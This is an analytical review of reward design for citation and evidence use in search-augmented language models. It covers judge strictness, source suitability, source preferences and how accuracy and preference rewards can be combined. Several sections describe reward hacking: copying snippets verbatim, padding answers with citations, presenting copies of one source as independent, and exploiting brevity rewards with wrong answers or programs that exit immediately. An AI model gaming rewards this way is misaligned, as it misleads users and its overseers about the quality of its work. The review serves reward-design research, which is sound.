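When a question has a single correct answer, developers usually reward only that answer, so a model can succeed by guessing or by checking just one of the clues in the question. *Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes Citation-aware Rubric Rewards, which give a model extra reward when its correct answer comes with the evidence for each step.

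An invented question shows how the bonus works: "Which river runs through the town where the architect of a certain orchestra's concert hall was born?" Before training, a language model breaks the question into statements that each take one step:

1. The orchestra plays in hall H.
2. Architect A designed hall H.
3. Architect A was born in town T.
4. River R runs through town T.

A judge model checks whether the policy's answer names the hall, the architect, the town and the river. It then reads the cited pages and marks each statement they support. Finally, software starts from the river and follows the supported statements from one name to the next, and only the statements it can reach count.

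Suppose the cited pages support statements 1, 3 and 4, but none says who designed the hall. The software starts at the river and reaches the town through statement 4 and the architect through statement 3. It can't reach the hall from the architect, so statement 1 doesn't count even though a page supports it. The score is 2 out of 4. Without this rule, a model could earn credit for well-documented facts that have nothing to do with its answer.

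The total reward is

$$R = 0.7\,A + 0.3\,A\,\frac{E}{E_{\max}}$$

where $A$ is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, $E$ is the share of statements that count, and $E_{\max}$ is the highest such share among the answers sampled for that question. A correct answer with the best evidence in its group earns 1, a correct answer with half as much earns 0.85, and a correct answer with none earns 0.7. A wrong answer earns 0 however well it cites.

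The bonus matters more as the model improves. If four answers earn 1, 0.85, 0.7 and 0, the average is 0.64. The correct answer without evidence earns 0.7, which is above average, so training makes it more likely. If the wrong answer becomes a correct one without evidence, the average rises to 0.81, so both answers without evidence are below average and training makes them less likely.

Zhang and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, on 2,234 questions. They limited the models to 64,000 tokens per question in training, then tested them with that limit and with twice that limit. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over four tests of difficult web searches.

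| Reward | 4B, 64,000 tokens | 4B, 128,000 tokens | 30B, 64,000 tokens | 30B, 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 22.8 | 30.3 | 29.3 | 37.6 |
| Correct answer only | 27.8 | 28.7 | 35.6 | 37.0 |
| Correct answer, with credit for near misses | 28.5 | 30.5 | 33.7 | 38.4 |
| Correct answer and cited evidence | 32.8 | 36.6 | 38.2 | 43.0 |

With the longer limit, models rewarded only for correct answers did slightly worse than before reinforcement learning, while models with the evidence bonus gained 5 to 6 points. This fits the researchers' explanation that rewarding only the answer teaches models to take shortcuts, because a model that stops after checking one clue benefits little from a longer limit.

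The method in the third row tests whether the improvement could have come from any more detailed reward. It gives wrong answers partial credit for finding some of the right names along the way, without looking at citations, and it helped much less. The two methods also differ in which answers get the extra credit, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of citations.

These tests measure whether answers are correct, not how good the citations are. They show that requiring evidence can make a model better at finding answers. That is a stronger reason for developers to adopt such a reward than tidier references. The reward is less strict about citations than it looks, because the judge checks each statement against all the cited pages together. A link therefore gets the same credit even if it follows the wrong sentence. The method also needs questions that break down into steps and have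 a known final answer, unlike most questions people ask chatbots.

### Strict and lenient judges

DR Tulu, DeepRubric and Citation-aware Rubric Rewards all rely on a judge model to decide whether a page supports a claim. Leung and colleagues tested eight such judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Their test report covered 25 subjects and contained 624 claim-citation pairs, and about 60% of its claims had planted errors. For each pair, every judge decided whether the cited page was relevant and whether it supported the claim, which made 1,248 decisions per judge. The researchers determined the correct labels by combining the verdicts of six models with a human review of every decision.

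The judges' $F_1$ scores for support ranged from 0.649 to 0.750, with too much uncertainty to rank them. Price did not predict quality, although the most expensive judge cost 49 times as much as the cheapest. Judges with similar scores made different mistakes. GPT-5.4 mini rejected 18% of the citations that supported their claims, while GPT-OSS-120B rejected 47%. Their $F_1$ scores and the share of citations that supported their claims imply that GPT-5.4 mini accepted about 14% of the unsupportive citations and GPT-OSS-120B about 2%.

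Suppose a developer gives 1 point for a citation the judge accepts, takes away 1 point for a citation it rejects, and gives 0 when the model leaves the claim out.

| | GPT-5.4 mini (lenient) | GPT-OSS-120B (strict) |
|---|---|---|
| $F_1$ on support | 0.671 | 0.649 |
| Average reward for a citation that supports its claim | +0.63 | +0.06 |
| Average reward for a citation that doesn't | −0.72 | −0.95 |
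| Include the claim if the chance of support is above | 53% | 94% |

With a perfect judge, the model would learn to include a claim when it is more than 50% confident that the cited source supports it. The lenient judge produces a threshold close to this, but the strict judge trains the model to omit a claim unless it is almost certain that the source supports it. The model's reports would then be short and leave out much that it could have supported.

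Under DR Tulu's formula, a strict judge would encourage a model to replace facts with remarks too general to need a source. A sentence that needs no citation scores 1, while a well-supported claim scores less on average because the judge sometimes rejects it. This gap grows as the judge gets stricter. The rubric counteracts this incentive, since general remarks rarely meet its criteria.

The lenient judge is dangerous because of the kinds of bad citations it accepts. Leung and colleagues found that, across all eight judges, the planted errors hardest to detect were wrong attributions, understated numbers and mixtures of truth and falsehood. Judges rejected about 86% of these, compared with nearly all claims that reversed the truth. A model writes many thousands of answers during training, and the errors the judge accepts become more likely. The model could learn to keep the gist of a source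 but get the details wrong.

Leung and colleagues did not train a model, so these effects on training are inferences. Their test was also unusual because it used a single report full of planted errors. If 90% of a model's citations are already sound, a judge has few bad citations to wrongly accept and many good ones to wrongly reject, so being too strict would probably be the more common problem. The researchers also recommend working on strictness first.

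Some of the disagreement comes from the task itself. On the 115 decisions about support where the six labelling models disagreed, each matched the final human label only 43% to 67% of the time. The question about relevance caused even more disputes, partly because it was worded to include whether the page provides supporting information. Judges then split over pages that covered the right subject but contradicted the claim, so clearer instructions might help more than a bigger model.

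In the DR Tulu experiments, Shao and colleagues tested a weak judge by repeating the first 1,000 training steps using Qwen3 8B, the model they had started from, to write the criteria and judge the reports. The trained model scored 85.3 on ScholarQA-CS2, compared with 85.8 when OpenAI's models filled those roles and 72.3 before reinforcement learning. A model can apparently learn a good deal about citing from a judge no more capable than itself, perhaps because checking whether a passage supports a sentence is easier than finding the passage.

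### Copying, padding and other ways to collect the reward

The clearest way to exploit a citation reward is to copy a sentence word for word from a snippet, because the copy will always match it. Shao and colleagues give this as an example of reward hacking that their system can suppress, since the model that writes the criteria is given the reports and can add a criterion against copying. They don't report how often copying happened. The judge's instructions may encourage it. In the version that Zhu and colleagues adapted from DR Tulu, the description of full support includes the phrase "Statement and snippet parts are almost identical". That standard does little to reward a model for combining two sources in its own words.

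The evidence that models pad answers with extra citations comes mostly from the precautions researchers take against it. Zhang and colleagues read at most 20 cited URLs per answer, so that a model can't gain by citing everything it opened. Zhu and colleagues ignore cited spans of fewer than four words or 18 characters, but they also give a bonus for six different citations, which encourages models to cite more. Neither group measures how much padding occurs with and without these limits.

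A published example of DR Tulu's work, on a genetic variant linked to migraine, may show padding. The model attaches citations to its suggestions for future experiments as well as to its facts. For the statement that catalogues of variants emphasise the need for laboratory studies, it cites a page whose title mentions 90 harmful variants reported for another disease. The paper lists only the page's title, so the text may still support the statement, but that seems unlikely.

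An evaluation can miss such cases too. In the test this example comes from, Shao and colleagues told the judge to count a source as supporting a claim if only its title was available and the title suggested the paper was relevant. For those sources, the judge checks only whether the source is on topic, so a model can pass without reading beyond the title.

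## Source quality, and whether standards change with the question

DR Tulu's citation reward gives full credit for citing a runners' forum on a medical question if the forum contains the claim. Most people would want a better source for a claim about a medicine than for one about running shoes. Search-augmented models cite different kinds of sources on different subjects, but a search engine alone can produce that pattern, and there is little evidence on how much of it comes from reward.

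### What a changing standard would look like

A model has a context-dependent evidence standard if it requires more or better support for some questions than for others. It might cite one source for the height of a mountain and several for a disputed claim about a diet. It might accept a food blog on how long to rest a steak, but look for a health agency or a clinical trial on how long to take an antibiotic. If it found only a blog on the antibiotic, it would search again, warn the reader or decline to answer. Any of these responses would be the clearest sign of a standard, because it would show that the model treats some sources as inadequate for the question.

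Counting citations by subject can't show whether a model changes its standards with the question, because the available pages also differ. Suppose a search engine returns ten pages for each of two questions, one about an antibiotic and one about steak. Six of the antibiotic pages come from health agencies and journals, but only one of the steak pages does. A model that picks its citations at random will cite such sources 60% of the time for the antibiotic and 10% of the time for steak, so it will look more careful about medicine even though it applies no standard. To tell whether the difference comes from the model or the search results, researchers need to know which pages the model was given, or to give it the same pages and change only the question or the source's name.

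### Sources on high-stakes subjects

The broadest count comes from CiteTrace, the dataset behind *Verified Misguidance*. The researchers took 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange communities, on subjects from medicine and law to cooking and programming. In March and April 2026, they put every question to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity, with a prompt that expressed no preference among sources. They downloaded the cited pages and had GPT-4o mini classify each by subject and type. This gave them 761,495 citations to evaluate.

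The study's suitability grid, in which a score of 2 or below is a failure, includes these rows:

| Subject of the page | Official | Research | News | Wiki or forum | Blog or social media | Company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, law | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Finance | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Science | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Programming and data | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Shopping and travel | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
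| Everyday life | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Forums get the top score for programming because developers test each other's answers on sites such as Stack Overflow. Ten experts in each subject also rated that subject's row, and every score in the grid was less than 2 points from their consensus.

Overall, 27.1% of the citations failed. The rate was 38.3% for pages about medicine, law and finance, and 21.1% for everything else.

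The grid is much stricter on medicine and law, where mistakes matter most, so the failure rate could be higher there even if the models cited the same mix of sources on every subject. Wikis, forums, blogs and social media made up 23.4% of citations on medicine and law, compared with 48.8% on all other subjects. Only these sources can score 1, and only on medicine and law, so the number of 1s in the published totals is the number of times the models cited them there.

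The models therefore did use better sources on medicine, law and finance than on other subjects. If they had used their overall mix of sources on every subject, about 57% of citations on those three would have failed under the grid, compared with about 24% of the rest. The actual gap is only about half as wide. The grid's stricter scores for medicine, law and finance more than account for the higher failure rate on those subjects.

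This improvement may reflect the pages that search tools offered the models, rather than a stricter standard for medicine. Health agencies and courts publish a lot about medicine and law, but few official bodies publish anything about resting a steak. Google's guidelines for its search raters also treat health, law and money as subjects that need especially credible sources. CiteTrace covers only the pages that models cited, because providers don't give the access needed to compare them with the pages that the search tools offered.

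The grid also uses the subject of the cited page rather than the subject of the question. If a model cites a blog post about office chairs to answer a question about back pain, GPT-4o mini may classify the post as shopping, a subject in which no source can fail. A second grid in the study compares what the user wants, such as a fact or a set of instructions, with the purpose of the page. A forum discussion scores 2 as a source for a fact and 4 for instructions. Only 5.1% of citations failed this test, and the models hardly differed on it.

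The researchers couldn't download 36.8% of the citations. Forums and blogs blocked them most often, so the researchers describe their failure rates as lower bounds and estimate that the missing pages would add 7 to 9 points to the rate on high-stakes subjects. However, about a quarter of the missing citations were PDFs and similar files, which are often official documents or research papers, and including those would lower the failure rate.

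### Suitable sources and supported claims

The models that chose the most suitable sources were often the worst at reporting what those sources contained. In the table, a claim counts as unsupported if the page doesn't contain it or has only loosely related material.

| Model | Cites official bodies | Cites blogs and social media | Unsuitable source | Unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 41.8% | 5.3% | 8.0% | 42.3% |
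| GPT-5 mini | 31.2% | 13.0% | 14.2% | 44.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.8% | 26.7% | 24.8% | 40.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (reasoning) | 19.3% | 26.0% | 24.6% | 42.6% |
| Sonar | 15.8% | 33.7% | 30.0% | 34.1% |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 13.3% | 36.2% | 31.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.3% | 32.9% | 30.1% | 33.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.3% | 33.3% | 33.5% | 30.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.8% | 34.5% | 31.7% | 13.1% |
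| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.8% | 31.8% | 30.1% | 12.3% |

Two of the study's examples show that a source's quality and its support for a claim can differ sharply. Asked why people should avoid exercise after giving blood, Claude Haiku cited a fitness company's blog and repeated it almost word for word. The claim was fully supported, but the source scored 1. Asked about the severity of Covid-19, GPT-5 cited an archived page from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, for the claim that about 99.4% of infected people did not die. The source scored 5, but the judge marked the claim as fabricated because the page doesn't contain that number.

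The second verdict is too harsh. The CDC page estimates 146.6 million infections and 921,000 deaths, so 99.4% survived. GPT-5 had done a calculation from the source that a reader could repeat. A measure that counts this as fabrication favours models that copy sentences over models that work something out, so OpenAI's high failure rate may partly reflect how its models use sources.

The researchers also extracted claims differently by provider. For OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity, they took the two sentences before each citation marker, which can include text that the citation was not meant to support. For Anthropic, they used the "cited_text" field in the company's data. In the blood donation example, this text almost exactly matches the blog, so either Claude Haiku copied the blog or the field contains an excerpt from it. If the field contains excerpts, the judge was largely comparing pages with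 themselves, and Anthropic's low failure rate means little. These problems affect the last column of the table but not the columns on source types.

Even if the measurements are right, the trade-off isn't inevitable. Sonar Reasoning Pro made about half as many unsupported claims as Sonar, while its share of unsuitable sources rose by only 1.5 points. Google's models did fairly badly on both measures.

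Rewarding a model for citations that support its claims could make source quality worse. A blog post often states a claim in one plain sentence, while an official page may give a table or a careful qualification. If blogs are easier to cite accurately, training that rewards only accurate citation may lead a model to cite them more often. *Verified Misguidance* didn't test this, but it gives developers a reason to measure source suitability whenever they reward support.

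Asking for more citations could similarly lower source quality. In answers with up to five citations, 22.4% of citations were to unsuitable sources, compared with 31.7% in answers with more than 20. Some of this difference must come from differences between models, since GPT-5 uses few citations and its sources are good.

### How much the provider explains

According to the study's abstract, differences between providers explain 88% to 96% of the variance in citation quality. The researchers divided the differences between the ten models into differences between companies and differences between models from the same company. Companies accounted for 96% of the differences in suitability and 88% of those in citation support. These percentages describe only how the models differed from one another, so they don't show that a model's maker almost completely determines how good its citations are.

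Most of the variation is between individual citations, because every model cites both good and bad sources. The provider accounts for only about 4% of the variation in suitability and 7% of the variation in support, as calculated from the published spread of scores.

The researchers attribute the provider effect mainly to search tools, since two models from the same company use the same tool. But such models usually also share training data, reward methods and written guidelines, any of which could make them cite similar sources. The search tool also isn't the only influence on which sources a model cites. GPT-5 mini used the same tool as GPT-5, but cited blogs and social media more than twice as often and had nearly twice the rate of unsuitable sources. It may have searched for different things, or chosen differently among the same results.

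In the paper's appendix, the researchers acknowledge that their data can't separate the effect of the search from the effect of the model. They also warn that the rankings could reverse within a few months. Several of the tested models now have successors, so the table only shows results as of spring 2026.

### Which source wins when two disagree

Controlled experiments can remove the search engine. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) showed models two tables about a fictional person, building or event. The tables disagreed on one detail, such as a date of birth, and both versions were equally plausible. The study attributed each table to an invented source, such as a civil registry, a local newspaper, a named person or a social media user, and asked the model which version was right. Because the subjects and sources were fictional, the models couldn't rely on facts or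 reputations from pretraining.

They measured how far the source's name changed the model's choice:

$$\text{preference} = P(A \mid \text{sources named}) - P(A \mid \text{no sources named})$$

If a model gives version A a 50% chance without sources, and a 65% chance when A is attributed to a registry and B to a social media user, its preference for the registry is 15 percentage points. The researchers showed each pair in both orders.

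All 13 open models in the experiment favoured a version with a named source over one without. Their combined rankings put government first and newspapers second, followed by individual people and social media users. Eleven of the 13 ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers.

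Repeating the weaker source's table reversed this ranking. When the same social media user's table appeared twice and the government's appeared once, every model favoured the social media version, with an average shift of 30 points. Identical tables from two different users produced a similar shift of 34 points. But when the researchers named both users above a single table, the shift was only 6 points and the models still favoured the government. The models therefore responded mostly to repeated text and hardly at all to the number of people who agreed. This weakness matters in practice because search results often contain several copies of the same press release.

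Most models chose the better of two sources, but there is no sign that they required a source to be good enough. When Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered", most models rarely chose it, even when neither version had a source and nothing favoured one over the other. Naming the sources changed this very little for most models.

The models' stated views didn't reliably predict their behaviour. When asked directly which of two sources was more credible, they usually favoured the same source as when they chose between conflicting tables, and more strongly. But in 38 of 195 comparisons, a model's direct answer significantly contradicted its choice between the tables.

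The researchers also trained Gemma 3 4B to resist repetition. They showed it examples in which one table appeared twice, and trained it to give the same probabilities as when each table appeared once. The training used newspapers and individual people as sources, and the tests used governments and social media users. Together with a prompt to consider credibility, the training cut the effect of repeating a social media post from 33.2 points to 7.2. The preference for government over social media rose from 3.4 points to 9.1. The method was imitation rather than reward, but the results show that training can change how a model weighs sources, and that the change can carry over to kinds of source it wasn't trained on.

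These experiments used older models, which had to pick an option without reasoning first. They also don't compare subjects such as medicine and cooking, so they show a general ranking of sources, not whether that ranking changes with the question.

### Preferences that change with the subject

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) measured how models' preferences between sources vary with the subject. The researchers gave 12 models pairs of articles or products with equivalent content but different source labels, and asked which was better. When models recommended papers for a seminar, those labelled as coming from the New England Journal of Medicine were chosen in 96% of their comparisons on health and 19% on computer vision. The electronics retailer Best Buy was chosen in 97% of its comparisons for electronics and 51% for groceries.

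The content was the same and no search engine was involved, so these preferences came from the models. This is the best evidence here that models' source preferences change with the subject, but matching a source to its field is only part of an evidence standard. A model may prefer a medical journal for a medical question and still repeat a claim from a blog when it finds nothing better.

Source labels also mattered with real news. Khan and colleagues took 3,855 events from AllSides, a site that collects left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles on the same story, and asked models to choose one of the three articles for each event. Most of the larger models favoured articles from left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the outlets' names were swapped, the models tended to choose by name rather than by article. They chose right-leaning articles much more often when those articles carried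 a centrist outlet's name.

Telling the models not to favour any source had little effect, and sometimes strengthened the preference. A specific instruction worked better in a separate test with Amazon sellers. GPT-4.1 Nano chose the cheapest offer 70% of the time when told to prioritise price, up from 48.4%. For a developer who wants better medical sources, naming the kinds of source to use might therefore work better than telling the model to be impartial or careful.

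Khan and colleagues leave open what causes the preferences, but their experiments give some clues. Two models built on the same pretrained version of Llama, one trained by Meta and the other on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, had markedly different preferences, so later training can change them. How often an outlet appears near the phrase "journalistic standards" in common training datasets did not explain the rankings. Fox News appears near it often but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC appear near it less often and ranked high.

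### Where people want a citation

An evidence standard also covers which claims need a citation. In *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, Ando and Harada (2026) took 6,000 sentences that Wikipedia editors had tagged with a problem, such as vague wording, bias or a missing medical source. They paired sentences that had different kinds of problem and asked 402 people which one in each pair needed a citation more. After removing broken sentences, they had 2,596 judgements.

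People chose the medical sentence in 57% to 76% of pairs, depending on the other category. This fits the idea that people want more evidence on health. However, editors had already tagged the medical sentences as needing a medical source, while most of the others had different faults. People may have been reacting partly to how those sentences were written.

The researchers then gave 11 language models the same choices. The table shows how often people and four of the models chose certain kinds of sentence.

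| | Tagged as needing a citation | Contains a number | Contains a person's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 58.7% | 61.9% | 51.7% |
| GPT-5 | 68.6% | 61.6% | 48.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.1% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Llama 70B | 74.8% | 57.7% | 41.3% |
| Mistral Small | 64.5% | 48.0% | 43.9% |

Most models were more likely than people to cite the sentences that Wikipedia's editors had tagged. Ando and Harada suggest that the models learned this from Wikipedia, which is plausible because it is a common source of training text. The models were less likely than people to cite sentences with names or numbers, although GPT-5 and Claude nearly matched people on numbers.

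The models' judgments matched people's on 50% to 63% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. They matched most often on medical sentences. These scores are hard to interpret because only one person judged each pair. If two people would often disagree about the same pair, even a perfect model could not score much higher.

Ando and Harada also used about half of the judgements to train five models with DPO, and tested them on the rest. Agreement with people rose by 11.8% for Llama 1B, 9.7% for Mistral Large and 9.1% for Llama 3B. It fell slightly for Mistral Small and by 1.6% for Llama 70B. These are relative changes, and Llama 1B started from chance, so it reached only about 56% agreement. Preference data can therefore teach some models a little about where people want citations. The models chose between isolated sentences in the test, so it doesn't show whether they would place citations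 better in a real answer.

### A reward that depends on the subject

The grid from *Verified Misguidance* could supply a reward for suitable sources. A developer could rescale its scores from 1–5 to 0–1 and give the reward only when the page supports the claim. Suppose a model writes two answers to each of three questions, one citing a forum and the other an official page, and both pages support their claims. The last two columns show each answer's reward after subtracting the average for that question, as GRPO does.

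| Question about | Reward for forum | Reward for official page | Advantage of forum | Advantage of official page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamin C and colds | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Running shoes | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| A bug in some code | 1 | 0.75 | +0.125 | −0.125 |

Training would push the model strongly towards official pages on vitamin C and slightly towards forums on the bug, and would leave the choice open on shoes, so the standard would change with the question. Votes from Search Arena would not teach the model this standard. When the researchers pooled all subjects, voters there slightly favoured answers that cited forums and blogs.

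The developer would have to classify the question rather than the page. Otherwise, the model could avoid being scored under the medical row by citing pages that the classifier labels as everyday advice. The grid also scores sources by type, so an outdated official page gets full marks. Schuster and colleagues object more generally that no single ranking of sources is right in every context. Lobbyists can capture governments and other institutions, and on some subjects the people affected know more than the institutions do.

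This reward also teaches the model nothing when the search finds only forums on a medical question, because every answer citing one gets 0 and so every advantage is 0. To teach it not to rely on forums, the developer would also have to give some credit for saying that the evidence is too weak, much as some rewards give credit for "I don't know".

A developer could get some of the same benefit without training the model. CiteTrace suggests filtering sources on high-stakes subjects before the model sees them. This could improve citations quickly, but the model would be no more careful if the filter failed or if it answered from memory.

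### Independent sources and open disagreement

Five suitable sources for a claim about a diet may all rely on one small trial, so counting them makes the evidence look stronger than it is. In *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026) built a reward that accounts for sources sharing the same evidence and for how an answer handles sources that disagree.

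In one study, 256 answers from Yuanbao, a search assistant made by the Chinese company Tencent, had all passed an automatic check of the final answer. But 33.2% of them cited several web addresses that traced back to the same original evidence. An ordinary citation check would accept these answers, since each page does contain the claim.

The Cross-Source Evidence Grounding method puts an answer through up to six checks and stops at the first failure. The number of the failed check becomes the answer's label.

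| Label | Where the answer fails |
|---|---|
| 1 | The core claim has no citation to a real, relevant document |
| 2 | Fewer than two cited sources support the claim |
| 3 | The supporting sources all share one origin |
| 4 | The answer misses a disagreement among the documents |
| 5 | It misjudges how far agreeing sources support the claim, or doesn't say which source holds which view |
| 6 | It resolves a disagreement without properly weighing authority, date and consistency |
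| 7 | Nowhere |

An answer must pass the first five checks to earn a 7, and also the sixth if the sources disagree.

Suppose an answer states that a diet lowers blood pressure and cites a newspaper and a health website. The label is 3 if both took the claim from one press release. The label is 4 if they rely on separate trials but the answer ignores a third trial in the search results that found no effect. The label is 7 if the answer reports the third trial, attributes each result to its source and explains why the larger, more recent trial deserves more weight.

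Few of Yuanbao's answers reached the later checks, so Zhao and colleagues had to create most of their examples. They kept real questions and documents, added documents where an example needed a conflict or a second origin, and rewrote the answers to pass or fail at a chosen check. They then trained small reward models to run the checks. The 4-billion-parameter model correctly labeled 83.9% of the 1,160 examples in their benchmark.

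Finally, they used this model to train another, Qwen3 8B. The reward was $(y-1)/6$, where $y$ is the label, so a label of 3 gives a reward of 0.33 and a label of 7 gives 1. The reward did not measure whether the answer was correct. They also fixed the question, the search and the retrieved documents in advance, so the model could change only what it wrote.

On 512 sets of documents, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as an independent judge, the average label rose from 2.83 to 4.19, and the share of answers labeled 5 to 7 rose from 19.1% to 40.2%. The documents stayed the same, so better search can't explain the improvement. This is much stronger evidence about the effect of reward than a comparison of finished products, which differ in both search tools and training.

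The result shows that reward can change how a model uses evidence, but not that its answers became more accurate. The method also applies the same standard to every subject. It requires two independent sources for a cake recipe, just as it does for a drug dose, which is too strict for most recipes. It does add an extra check for contested claims.

The reward can also encourage misleading answers when only one original source exists. An honest answer can then score at most 3, even if it states that all the reports rely on the same trial. Suppose a model writes four answers. Three score 3, but the fourth presents copies of one report as independent, and the reward model incorrectly scores it 7. Their rewards are 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 and 1, with an average of 0.5. Under GRPO, the misleading answer would get an advantage of +0.5 and become more likely.

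To test for this problem, Zhao and colleagues work out the highest label that an honest answer could earn from each set of documents, which they call the "honest ceiling". If an answer scores above it, either the judge made a mistake or the model has learned to pass off copies as independent evidence. Both can raise the average label in the same way as real improvement, so anyone who uses this reward should check scores against the ceiling. A developer could also reduce the incentive to pass off copies by giving extra credit when the model discloses that its answer relies on a single source.

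### What could cause the differences

Models cite fewer blogs and forums on medicine and law than on other subjects, and in controlled tests they favour a medical journal for medical papers. These findings don't show how the behaviour arose. Models could learn which sources people respect during pretraining, since health articles often cite agencies and journals. The behaviour could also come from supervised examples, a company's written guidelines, a search engine's ranking, or raters who prefer a respectable source on a medical question.

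The training experiments show that preference data and reward can change parts of this behaviour. However, none used a reward with different standards for different subjects, or traced a commercial model's behaviour to a particular stage of its training.

A developer with access to earlier versions of a model could test whether training causes it to apply different source standards to different subjects. The developer could write matched questions about medicine and cooking, supply only a blog post as evidence for each, and record how often the model asserts the claim, requests another search or adds a warning. Repeating the test on versions saved before and after each stage of training would show when any difference between the subjects appeared. To test the effect of reward, the developer could then train two copies from the same starting point, one with the same source standard for every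 subject and the other with a stricter standard for medicine. If only the second copy became more cautious about the medical blog posts, the stricter reward would be the likely cause.

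## Combining accuracy rewards with preference rewards

A stricter standard for medical sources would be only one part of a chatbot's reward, because developers also want answers that people like to read. Each answer then has at least two scores, one for accuracy and one for preference, which developers must combine into a single number for the training algorithm. They can add the scores, count preference only when the answer passes a factual check, or maximise preference while keeping accuracy above a minimum.

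An invented example shows how these methods differ. A user asks, "Will antibiotics clear up my cold faster?" The first answer says yes and praises the user for acting early. Raters like it, but it is wrong, since antibiotics don't work on the viruses that cause colds. The second says no and adds nothing else. The third says no, explains why, and suggests ways to ease the symptoms. The table gives each answer's total under the three methods.

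| Answer | Accuracy | Preference | Sum, 50% preference | Sum, 80% preference | Gate | Constraint, $\lambda = 0$ | Constraint, $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasing but wrong | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Correct but plain | 1 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Correct and pleasing | 1 | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 1.8 |

### Adding the scores

In a weighted sum, the reward is

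$$R = (1-w)\,a + w\,p$$

where $a$ is accuracy, $p$ is preference and $w$ is the weight on preference. The correct and pleasing answer has the highest total until $w$ passes 91%. But the model may not produce that answer. If it writes only the other two, the wrong one wins as soon as $w$ passes 67%.

GRPO can reinforce the wrong answer even when the best one is in the group. With 80% of the weight on preference, the three answers' total rewards average 0.69, so the pleasing wrong answer gets an advantage of +0.03 and the plain correct one gets −0.17. *GDEPO* (2026) proves more generally that a correct answer can receive a negative advantage when other rewards enter the total.

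The example also assumes that a model trying to be accurate always succeeds. Suppose it gives the plain correct answer only 10% of the time it tries, and otherwise gives an equally plain wrong one. Trying to be accurate then earns $0.1(1-w) + 0.4w$ on average, while the pleasing wrong answer still earns $0.9w$. The safe limit for $w$ falls from 67% to 17%, so a weight that works on easy questions can still teach the model to give pleasing wrong answers to hard ones.

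*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) analyses this imbalance for rewards with equal weights. In one case, a model that aims for brevity always achieves it and is also correct 10% of the time, for an average total reward of 1.1. If it aims for correctness instead, it is correct 91% of the time and brief 10% of the time, for an average of 1.01. In the paper's mathematical model, GRPO leads the policy to aim for brevity even if it starts out aiming for correctness nine times as often.

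The researchers saw the same failure when they trained Qwen and Llama models on mathematics and programming. A small Qwen model had to find the remainder when $46^{925}$ is divided by 21. When trained for correctness alone, it worked through the problem in 205 tokens and got the correct answer, 4. It answered 1 in eight tokens after training on the sum of correctness and brevity rewards. Other models earned a reward for fast programs by writing programs that exited immediately. Lowering the weight on the easier reward delayed the collapse but did not prevent it, and a weight that was safe for one model size failed for another.

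None of these experiments used a preference reward, and pleasing a rater isn't always easier than being right. Adding two rewards together can also work when the second covers something the first doesn't. In Chen and colleagues' experiments at Meta, for example, a small reward for answers that a judge preferred raised the model's win rate with little loss of factual precision.

### Counting preference only after a factual check

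A gate removes the reward for pleasing wrong answers. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons on reinforcement learning, gives the general form as the main reward plus other rewards multiplied by a gate, which is near zero when the answer is wrong. If the factual check is pass or fail, this becomes

$$R = a + a\,p$$

The wrong answer in the example earns 0, however much people like it. The plain correct answer earns 1.4 and the correct and pleasing one earns 1.8, so preference still matters. Difficulty no longer reverses the ranking either, because a model that is right in 10% of its attempts earns 0.14 on average, which is more than 0. The evidence bonus that Zhang and colleagues gave only for correct answers is another gate of this kind.

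For an agent that searches before it answers, *What Broke & Why* recommends a gradual gate:

$$R = F_1 + F_1\,\sigma(F_1)\,(\text{grounding} + \text{cost} + \text{redundancy} + \text{action penalty})$$

Here $F_1$ scores the final answer and $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function from the Bradley-Terry model. The rewards in brackets count at 73% of their value when the answer is perfect, at 31% when $F_1$ is 0.5, and not at all when $F_1$ is 0. Without the $F_1$ in front, they would still count at 50% for a wrong answer, since $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5. If the terms for cost and redundancy are deductions, they also drop to zero when $F_1$ is 0, so the agent isn't penalized for a long, wasteful search that fails.

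Li and colleagues compared a gate with a sum on Qwen3 4B, again rewarding correctness and brevity. The model trained with the gate solved 58.1% of problems at least once in four attempts, compared with 22.0% for the model trained with the sum. The gated model's answers were 44% shorter than those of a model trained for correctness alone, so it had learned from the brevity reward too.

The method also chooses which reward should control the gate. It trains the model briefly on each reward alone and picks the reward that changes the model least, on the theory that a reward with an easy shortcut changes the model more. This test picked correctness in every setting tried. It might be less reliable for factual questions, where a model can pass some checks by refusing to answer, which is also a large change.

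### When the check is wrong or every answer fails

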